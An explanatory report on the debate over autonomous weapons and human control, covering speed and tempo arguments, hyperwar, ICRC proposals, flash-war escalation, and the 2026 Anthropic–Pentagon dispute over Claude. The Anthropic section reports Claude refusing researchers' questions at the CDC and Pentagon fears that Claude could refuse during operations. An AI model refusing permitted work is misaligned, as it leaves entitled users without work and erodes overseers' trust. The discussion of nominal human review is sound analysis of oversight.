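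American policy sets a similar limit. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they did not select people as targets. These attacks correspond to the two problems in the table, a missile too fast for a person to approve the shot and a salvo too large for a person to approve each shot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the 2023 revision exempts such defences from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added an exemption for systems that defend unmanned vehicles. Those vehicles have no crew to protect, so that exemption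 goes slightly beyond the original case for saving lives.

Advocates can also argue that people under time pressure are a poor benchmark for judging a machine's safety. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook the airliner for a combat aircraft descending towards them. But the case doesn't show that an automatic mode would have spared the airliner, because that would have depended on the firing rule someone had written.

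### The tempo argument

The tempo argument concerns the speed of an opponent's decisions rather than the speed of an incoming missile. Suppose Red wants to cross a river that has two bridges, and Blue defends both with one group of drones. Red needs four minutes to notice a change, decide and redirect its vehicles, and Blue needs ten. Red heads for the north bridge. Blue's drones reach it ten minutes later, but by then Red has seen them coming and turned south. Each of Blue's decisions was correct for the situation it had observed, but Blue loses because that situation no longer exists when its orders take effect.

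In Boyd's model, therefore, a side gains by being faster than its opponent. In the 28-second cycle used earlier, a side that removed the officer's approval would complete three and a half cycles while its opponent completed one. If the opponent then removed its own officer's approval, that advantage would vanish, and both sides would look for more time to save. Unlike the deadline argument, which calls only for software fast enough to meet the deadline, the tempo argument sets no limit on speed, because the speed each side needs depends on how fast the other has become.

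American officials applied the argument from speed to weapons well before today's language models. Robert Work, who founded Project Maven, was the best-known advocate of the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on AI and robotics to keep the American lead. In a passage about the strategy, reproduced by OODA Loop, The Cipher Brief predicted that weapons would have to move from intelligence to attack too fast for "determination by human beings", so onboard software would decide instead.

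The idea of "hyperwar", in which humans make almost none of the decisions in the decision cycle, took its present form in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article by John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition. Their definition, quoted in the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, says that responses would become nearly instantaneous. Husain told C4ISRNET that year that AI would shrink the cycle "to nothingness". Commanders would still supply intent, but machines could conduct much of the war.

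In a later essay, Husain and Allen argue that concurrency of action, along with speed, makes hyperwar new. People would give broad instructions, and machines would then plan, carry out and adapt the mission, making thousands of individual decisions without further input. Concurrency matters because a person handles approvals one at a time. If each of 200 drones needs a 5-second approval from the same officer, the last one waits almost 17 minutes. Adding officers shortens the wait, but they then need time to coordinate with one another.

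Husain also expected autonomy to reduce the advantages of rich countries. The United States spends heavily on training pilots, whereas a poorer opponent could develop software in simulation and copy it into every aircraft. An older fighter without a cockpit might beat a newer one with a pilot, because it could make turns that a human body can't withstand. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain argued that once autonomous weapons make the size of a force less critical, a small country with money and technology could gain far more influence.

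These are forecasts by a general and a technology executive whose company sold AI, and the examples are imagined. The reasoning about relative cycles is sound when both sides can act on their decisions and quick decisions are nearly as good as slow ones. Blue gains nothing from deciding in one second to defend the south bridge if its drones still take eight minutes to fly there. Hyperwar is most plausible where action is almost instant, as with jamming or attacks on computer networks, and least plausible where armies have to move fuel and people.

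Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reviewed Chinese-language writing on AI in warfare and found a similar idea among some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat would move too quickly for the human mind to follow. Commanders would then shift from in the loop to on the loop. Intelligent machines would do most of the fighting, and humans would plan and administer.

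Boyd's loop recurs in these writings. One Chinese defence-industry expert describes an "OODA 2.0", in which machines gather and analyse information, and an AI-enabled 3.0 that is still to come. PLA researchers also studied Deep Green, an American project of the 2000s meant to predict how a battle might develop and generate options for the commander. Its stated aim was to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". PLA thinkers borrowed many of their concepts from American work, so the Chinese and American versions of the argument do not independently confirm each other.

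The PLA's other major inspiration was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The PLA held seminars on the match, and according to Kania, influential strategists saw it as proof that AI could take an integral part in wartime decisions. The match was weak evidence for that, because both Go players can see the whole board, they take turns, and neither can interfere with what the other sees. Winning under those conditions doesn't show that a program can command forces when reports are false and radios are broken.

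Kania cautions against treating the singularity as Chinese policy. The PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy in 2017, its officers probably disagreed with one another, and some of them warned that AI was not "all powerful". Its command culture could encourage or discourage autonomy. Senior officers who distrust subordinates may welcome machines that bypass them, but officers who dislike delegating to people may also refuse to delegate to software. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* likewise describes the theorists' writings as "not authoritative". The writings show that the tempo argument has supporters on both sides of the Pacific, but not that China will act on it.

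### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, brought the argument from speed into official guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. Its chapter on the future cites both speed and adversaries' advances in AI as reasons the force may have to adopt fully autonomous systems. According to NDTV, the doctrine also says AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations".

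That goes well beyond missile defence. Joint targeting covers bridges, headquarters and depots as well as weapons in flight, and many of these targets impose no deadline close to 13 seconds. For those, the planners' case for autonomy has to rest on tempo. They state it as a possibility ("may require"), and in the passages that Bloomberg's reporters made public, they give no figures on how much faster a decision must be or for which targets.

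The same document warns that relying on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not provide. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". The revision, which the Pentagon has not released publicly, also expands the guidance on reducing civilian harm. The revision came a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process, and it is unclear whether they reflect lessons from Iran.

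One passage in the doctrine also suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to check whether the information about a target is accurate. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for something similar, such as an automatic comparison with public sites like Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. If software takes two seconds to do a check that would have taken an analyst an hour, the officer can have a more thoroughly checked target and still have time to think. Faster observing and orienting is an argument for removing the officer only if her decision then becomes the delay that matters.

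The doctrine leaves the existing rules in place for now. Separately, a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 as part of an order to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

### Cyber defence

A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives the most careful recent version of the speed argument, starting with computer networks. When someone discloses a flaw in a widely used program, defenders race to repair it before attackers exploit it. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker that cybersecurity researchers maintain, measures the mean time between disclosure and the first observed exploit. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by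 the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

A fall from a year to a day is a 365-fold reduction in about five years, and a further fall to a minute would be another 1,440-fold. The projected part is more doubtful than the measured part, and the mean can include only flaws for which somebody observed an exploit. Still, a defender who planned for months of warning clearly has a problem. Unlike the missile's deadline, this one keeps getting shorter because the opponent is getting faster, so the deadline and tempo arguments both apply to cyber defence.

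AI is one reason for the acceleration. The piece cites Anthropic's description of its model Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown flaws with little or no human input. It also cites the company's report that Claude found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in common open-source software, many of which had survived decades of expert review. The security specialist Sean Heelan concludes that a capable state's output of exploits now depends on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it can recruit. Defensive tools have begun to write repairs as well as find flaws, but a person usually has to approve each repair.

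If an attacker needs minutes and approval takes an hour, the approval may decide the outcome, but how much it matters depends on how long the rest of the response takes. If approving a repair takes an hour but testing it and installing it across an organisation takes ten days, skipping the approval saves less than half of one per cent of the time. If automation cuts all the other work to two minutes, the hour of approval becomes about 97 per cent of the delay. The cyber case is therefore strongest for organisations that have already automated nearly everything else, or for quick measures such as disconnecting an infected computer.

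Cyber defence also suits delegation because many of its actions can be undone. If software isolates a laptop by mistake, the user's morning is disrupted, but an administrator can reconnect it. Automatically patching a power station's control system is riskier, since a faulty patch can itself cause an outage. Striking back at the computers used in an attack is riskier still, because they may not belong to the attacker. The Directive does not help distinguish these cases, because the US Department of Defense excluded autonomous cyberspace capabilities from its scope.

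### Delay without safety

The same piece in The Cipher Brief raises the question of what the human reviewer does. If she repeats all of the AI's work, the force loses most of the speed it bought the AI for. If she doesn't, her approval may add little. For example, software might compile a list of targets from intercepted signals, images and records of people's movements. The reviewer can notice that a target looks absurd, but she can't verify the software's reasoning because she can't go through all the underlying data at the pace of the operation.

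Under pressure, human review can become a formality. The piece cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that generated target lists in Gaza, and a programme that didn't involve AI, in which Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain cloud systems for the US government. Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, so Microsoft hired American "digital escorts" to formally enter the engineers' changes. According to the piece's account of a 2025 ProPublica investigation, the escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes they were entering. Every change went through an American escort, who in practice approved whatever the engineers sent.

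The argument against nominal review is that the force accepts the delay of a human decision without getting its protection. On the warship, an officer who pressed the key for every track would still take 5 seconds each time, so six fast missiles would get past her, and she wouldn't have caught any mistakes.

This is a good argument against pretending that a person decides when the software does, and it applies to many systems that officials describe as safe because a human is in the loop. It doesn't show that the human should be removed. The piece says the force can either make the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its task until a person can check the output, or admit that the software decides and design the controls accordingly. The right remedy depends on the deadline. The warship can't slow the missiles, so admitting the delegation is the honest course. A suspected weapons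 store will usually still be there tomorrow, so a reviewer who has only 20 seconds to assess it should get more time.

The author also concedes that in some settings human reviewers catch obvious errors that software is likely to miss. The author claims that such errors are becoming rarer but gives no figures. Even if they are rare, review may still be justified when one error could lead to the bombing of a school.

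### When the radio link fails

Armies also give weapons autonomy because of jamming, which has nothing to do with how quickly people decide. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive approval even if the operator has an hour to spare. A perfect link would solve that problem, but it wouldn't give the warship any more than its 13 seconds.

Just Security describes several weapons of this kind. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia began using the V2U attack drone in February 2025. The drone can operate where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets on Russian airfields, while software on the drones could adjust their flight and identify and prioritise targets after the signal dropped. If they lost contact with the operator, earlier versions of the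 American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected.

Jamming can cut both the Switchblade and the V2U off from their operators, but the difference in how they respond matters more. The Switchblade carries on towards a target that a person chose, though that person can no longer change the decision. The V2U looks for a new target itself. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 also treated these behaviours differently. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost communications, it could not go on to engage targets that no authorised person had selected. The directive did allow machines to select incoming weapons as targets when time was short. The V2U is not evidence for the argument from speed, because it responds to a problem of radio engineering, which fibre-optic cables or better antennas might partly solve.

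### Limits that the advocates accept

Hardly anyone who makes the speed argument wants machines to decide everything. Husain told C4ISRNET that the choice to start hostilities belongs to humans. He thought a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and low-intensity conflict, while surveillance and other work that involves no force became steadily more automatic. He described the balance between people and machines as a critical factor in victory. He said too much human control would leave a force vulnerable to faster opponents, but "too little human control, too soon" would endanger transparency and safety. Four years later, in *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) warned about hyperwar and called for safer and more explainable AI.

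The American Security Project assigns tactical decisions to machines and strategic ones to people. It also calls for realistic wargames and tests before anyone relies on the systems, and says the likely results of fielding them too early include wrong targets and escalation.

These concessions are consistent with the deadline argument, since a ship's crew can let the Phalanx fire at missiles without letting it decide whether to go to war. They are harder to reconcile with the tempo argument. If the shorter cycle wins everywhere, an opponent who automates the trigger, and later the choice of operations, should beat a force that doesn't. An advocate who expects the limits on automation to last must therefore believe that judgement matters more than speed in some decisions. That belief is reasonable, but it means that a commander can't use tempo alone to decide what to delegate.

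The piece in The Cipher Brief comes closest to supplying a rule. Its author wants people to keep making the decisions in most of defence, including planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. Elsewhere, the author would distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from those that could spread. The author also admits that nobody has the evidence to justify trusting most of the autonomous capabilities now in service or under consideration. That evidence has to come from testing the systems under realistic conditions and deliberately trying to make them fail, and a fast-moving adversary does not justify skipping these tests. If the operator can't check the machine, much of the responsibility moves to the developers, the testers and the commanders who set its authority.

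Some manufacturers and armed forces already give weapons less autonomy than the technology allows. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a group, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that once an Altius has found a potential target, the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack.

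## The case for a human decision before force is used

Few defenders of human control deny that people are slow, but they argue that a decision to use force needs something software lacks. They disagree about what that is. Lawyers say it is judgement about particular circumstances. Moral critics say it is an understanding of what killing means, together with a person who can answer for it. Engineers and some AI companies say it is reliability. Campaigners often use all three arguments at once, but better software would undermine the argument from reliability, might weaken the legal one, and would have little effect on the moral one.

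### What the laws of war require

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, has three rules that matter here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to check the target, take steps to limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts change. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that each rule requires a person to judge the case at hand, and that whoever plans, orders or carries out an attack remains accountable for that judgement.

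Telling lawful targets from protected ones is hardest to automate when the target is a person. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base loses his protection from attack during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but keeps it if he only wants to make money. A soldier who lays down his rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is about to raise it. A white flag is also ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The law also protects soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves, so a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. The ICRC doubts that anyone could write a target profile that covers all these cases.

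Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, are easier to identify as lawful targets. But a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a military objective only while it does so, and a drone looking for such lorries could hit a similar one full of fleeing families. Whether an attack is proportionate is even more likely to change. Destroying a radar may have great military value on the morning of an air raid and very little the next day, and the number of civilians nearby can change by the hour.

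The user of an autonomous weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make throughout the area and period in which it is active. In an invented example, a commander releases a drone that attacks one type of army lorry, and each civilian lorry that passes has an independent 2 per cent chance of matching the target profile. If 40 pass in a day, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If the drone is active for only an hour and four pass, the chance is about 8 per cent. Limits on time and area make the commander's assessment easier, though neither figure determines whether the attack is lawful.

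This argument requires a person to make the judgement, but they can make it before activation if the weapon's behaviour and surroundings are predictable enough, so it doesn't strictly require a human in the loop. The rule on precautions is more demanding. Because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after the order, the ICRC holds that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient by themselves. An attacker also can't use a weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to intervene. If a different weapon would have let a person step in and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use that one. This is a serious problem for the tempo argument, because an attacker usually has some choice of weapon and pace. It matters less for a warship that has 13 seconds to respond and no slower weapon that would work.

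### Killing without understanding

Many critics would still object even if software could apply these rules as well as a good officer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to NDTV. In 2023, he and the ICRC's president issued a joint appeal that described machines' autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* lists the main moral objections as the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

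One argument for requiring a human decision is that an army wrongs people when it lets software decide to kill them, even if they are lawful targets, because nobody who understands death decided that they should die. A soldier who decides to shoot someone knows that a person will die, and can hesitate or refuse, whereas software only processes sensor readings, whether they come from a man or a lorry.

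A lot of killing in war is already done without considering the individuals killed, as when a gunner fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away. Defenders of the moral argument can answer that the gunner at least decides to kill whoever is at that place now, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know whether it will kill anyone, or where. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. The argument is strongest against software that searches a city for men with rifles. It has little force against an interceptor that hits a missile, since nobody is on board.

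### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher and kills him. The commander followed the manual, the developers never intended it to attack trucks, and the testers found an error rate that their superiors accepted. Each has a partial excuse, and punishing the drone would be pointless. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe an "accountability gap", in which legal and moral responsibility no longer match. They quote an old IBM training manual's rule that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. They worry partly about deterrence, because people take more care when they expect to be held responsible for the result.

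The usual reply is that commanders already answer for their subordinates and for weapons they don't steer, including torpedoes, minefields and shells in flight. The ICRC agrees with much of this. In its position paper, it leaves accountability for violations out of scope but insists that a human always makes the decision to launch, even when people speak loosely of the machine "deciding". A commander who sends a drone into a market knowing that it can't tell trucks from launchers is at fault in a familiar way.

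The reply works less well when nobody could have foreseen the mistake. If a sergeant commits a crime that his captain had no reason to expect, a court can try the sergeant. If software does something equally unexpected, a court must either blame a commander who did nothing wrong or accept that nobody is to blame. Zampaglione and colleagues see a particular danger in AI agents in battle-management systems, whose parts can interact in ways that no one programmed. The gap in responsibility is therefore a better argument against unpredictable weapons than against all autonomous ones.

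### A Ranger platoon in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) bases a soldier's case for human decision on his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

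People who favour delegation could cite the same story in their favour. Ramos had air support, good radios, elite troops and several sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. The officers of the Vincennes misread a display that was correct. Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome in Khowst by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He objects to letting AI make the decision instead of informing it.

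He thinks people add the ability to infer intent from context, behaviour and social cues. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Software compares the image with patterns it has learned and produces a probability. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." He argues that some of the software's gaps are not data problems, and names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among those who expect more data and computing power to close such gaps.

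The incident is weak evidence that human judgement prevents mistakes, because human judgement failed. It is better evidence about responsibility, since an identifiable person had made the decision and said so. Testing whether soldiers read the child by the road better than software does would require comparing them on the same scenes, with the same time to decide. If software made fewer fatal errors, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths, and defenders of the requirement would have to argue that dignity or responsibility justified them.

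Ramos limits his claim to close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter to confuse a sensor. The warship in the earlier example is in one of these settings.

### Systems that are not good enough yet

The practical argument is that present systems fail too often and that their users can't predict when they will fail. It doesn't depend on any permanent limit to what machines can do. Frequency and unpredictability are separate problems. If a drone's camera fails only in fog, a commander can keep the drone on the ground in fog. A camera that fails once in a thousand flights for no reason anyone can find may be more reliable overall, but the commander can't plan around its failures.

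War makes both problems worse. The ICRC points out that an enemy can hack a weapon or deceive its sensors, and that the weapon may interact with enemy systems in unforeseen ways. A swarm can also behave in ways that its users can describe only in terms of probabilities. Civilian engineers face fewer of these difficulties, yet the ICRC (2019) noted that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision, deactivation and predictability.

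Average error rates don't show how errors cluster, which is a problem for advocates of delegation if they argue that a weapon needs only to be better than the tired people it replaces. Unlike one officer's misreading of a scene, a fault in software copied to 500 drones can produce the same mistake 500 times before anyone notices.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that armies may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed so that people can intervene. It adds that human input at earlier stages can't replace control during use. Operating at human speed is feasible when a strike can be delayed, as with the suspected weapons store mentioned earlier, but not when defending against an incoming missile.

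### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

The ICRC has called for binding international rules since 2021. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which probably include weapons that incorporate machine learning and some swarms
- weapons designed or used to target people directly.

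It would allow the rest under restrictions. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The rules would limit how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of targets they engage. A person would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that isn't feasible, the weapons would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise themselves. States have not adopted these rules, and talks in Geneva in November 2026 produced only a two-year mandate to work out an instrument, according to A News.

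Applied to some typical weapons, the proposal gives these results:

| Weapon | Treatment under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches for soldiers | Banned |
| Drone whose learned behaviour its user can't predict | Banned |
| Drone that searches for borrowed civilian lorries | Not permitted, since the lorries are not military by nature |
| Drone that searches for tanks | Permitted within the restrictions |
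| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Permitted within the restrictions |
| Missile that homes in on a target a person chose | Not an autonomous weapon |

The ICRC counts defences against incoming munitions, such as the Phalanx and other close-in guns and the active protection systems on tanks, as autonomous weapons or as weapons with autonomous modes, and does not exempt them. They fall into the restricted group and fit it fairly well, because a missile is a military target by nature and armed forces already use such defences with an operator who can cancel or suspend an attack.

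The ICRC thus accepts the core of the deadline argument. Its proposal would not require the warship's officer to approve each interception, and the phrase "maximum extent feasible" allows for limits on supervision when the window is 13 seconds. The proposal makes no similar allowance for tempo. Its ban on targeting people also has no exception for urgency, so a base could not set a gun to shoot intruders automatically, however little time the guards had.

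On a plain reading, the ICRC's proposed restriction to places without civilians would have ruled out Israel's use of the Trophy system to protect tanks in Gaza, where civilians were certainly present. Waiting for a human decision would have endangered the tank crews. The same problem arises with an air-defence battery beside a town, even if the battery is there to protect the town. In these cases the ICRC's position is most open to the reply that a slow defence also leads to deaths, although shrapnel from an interception can kill bystanders too.

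The line between people and objects is also easier to defend legally than morally. Under the proposal, software could select a tank and kill the crew inside, but could not select a soldier standing next to it. The legal case is sound because a tank stays a military objective for longer than a soldier does and is easier to recognise. States drew a similar line in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. But if the moral objection is that a machine can't understand what it means to kill, it applies to the tank crew as much as to the soldier.

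### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability argument came before American courts in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the AI model Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction, and the company gave up most but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

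Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

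The word "today's" separates this position from the moral one. If a later Claude passed every test, Anthropic's stated objection would no longer apply, but someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill would still object. In a January essay, however, Amodei also discussed autonomous weapons as a route to "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a danger that more reliable weapons could make worse. Catholic theologians supported Anthropic in court, and *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports the claim that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching. An objection based on religious teaching would presumably remain even if the weapons passed their tests.

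The department's reply was mainly about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Both sides were therefore worried about a failure at a critical moment, since Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong people and the department feared that it would not work at all. But the department's authority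 doesn't settle whether Claude is reliable, because a weapon may be unfit for use even if an elected government has every right to decide how to use it.

Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

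Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached conflicting results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, though she noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

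The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on Anthropic's actions rather than its reasons for them. Steptoe explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority found that the law in its case does not. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that both laws required one.

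The majority based its view partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also discusses. She points out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the military version would behave in an operation.

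Lin's case was about punishment for speech, and the Washington case was about how much risk a buyer may refuse to accept, so neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it.

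## The case that automated responses cause accidental escalation

Critics who fear escalation worry that two automated systems could trade dozens of actions before anyone on either side understands the exchange. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war". It could happen even if both systems did exactly what their users wanted, whereas the dispute over Claude was about whether one system would do what its user wanted.

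Suppose Blue and Red patrol the same strait. Blue's ships automatically jam any drone that comes within two kilometres. When jamming cuts off a Red drone, Red's software sends three more to find the jammer. Blue's ships shoot when several drones approach together, because that looks like an attack, and Red's shore battery fires at any ship that shoots down Red's drones. A staff officer could defend each of these rules. But if the wind blows one Red drone too close to Blue's ships, a Blue ship will be on fire within a few minutes. Each side's officers will honestly blame the other, Blue's because Red sent a swarm at them and Red's because Blue attacked drones that had done nothing.

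Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe the underlying problem as "tight coupling", in which one action directly causes another and leaves little time or opportunity for a person to step in. They also distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state never meant to act, as with the drifting drone. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without knowing that it is crossing the other side's red line, as when Red sends three drones to look for a jammer. In ordinary use, "accidental escalation" covers both.

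Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two opposing swarms of autonomous weapons close together during a crisis. Each has to react to signs of attack within a split second, so if software mistakes a reflection of sunlight for a rocket flame, it could start the shooting. Better testing would help only a little. Each side keeps its rules secret, so the other can test against only a guess at them, and the two systems first interact during the crisis.

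### The crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" is modelled on the "flash crash", in which American shares lost nearly a trillion dollars within minutes and then regained most of it. The two federal regulators of these markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The company's program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

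High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so at about 2:41 their software began to sell as well. With few other buyers left, they increasingly sold to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades all counted as volume, and the fund company's program matched its pace to volume, so it sold faster. The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

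At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the price soon began to rise, even though the fund company's program kept selling for several more minutes. Many individual shares continued to fall because the firms that normally offer to buy them had withdrawn, and some sold for a cent. Prices had largely recovered by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices.

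The five-second pause was useful because it broke the chain of replies, even though nobody could have worked out the cause of the crash in that time. War has no exchange operator who can see both sides' orders and stop both sides at once, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Several trading firms protected themselves that afternoon by switching off their software, but a warship that stops responding may be destroyed.

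In another respect, the comparison overstates the danger of war, because most fighting has delays that trading lacks. Like the idea of hyperwar, it fits best where action is almost instant. Markets also show how an outsider could exploit coupled systems. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he never meant to fill. A third country that wanted Blue and Red to fight could similarly feed them false signals.

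### A model of two systems that answer each other

In an automated exchange of attacks, the rules determine the size of each reply, and speed affects how many replies occur before people can intervene. Suppose the first blow has size 1, and each side answers with k times the blow it has just received. The nth reply then has size kⁿ. If the software replies every 10 seconds, and people need five minutes to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it, 30 replies will occur before they can intervene.

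If each reply is k times as large as the blow before it, then with k = 1.3 the thirtieth reply is 1.3³⁰, or about 2,600, times the first blow. With k = 0.8, it is about a thousandth of the first blow, so the exchange has nearly ended by itself. That exchange still does harm, because all the blows together add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, times the first one.

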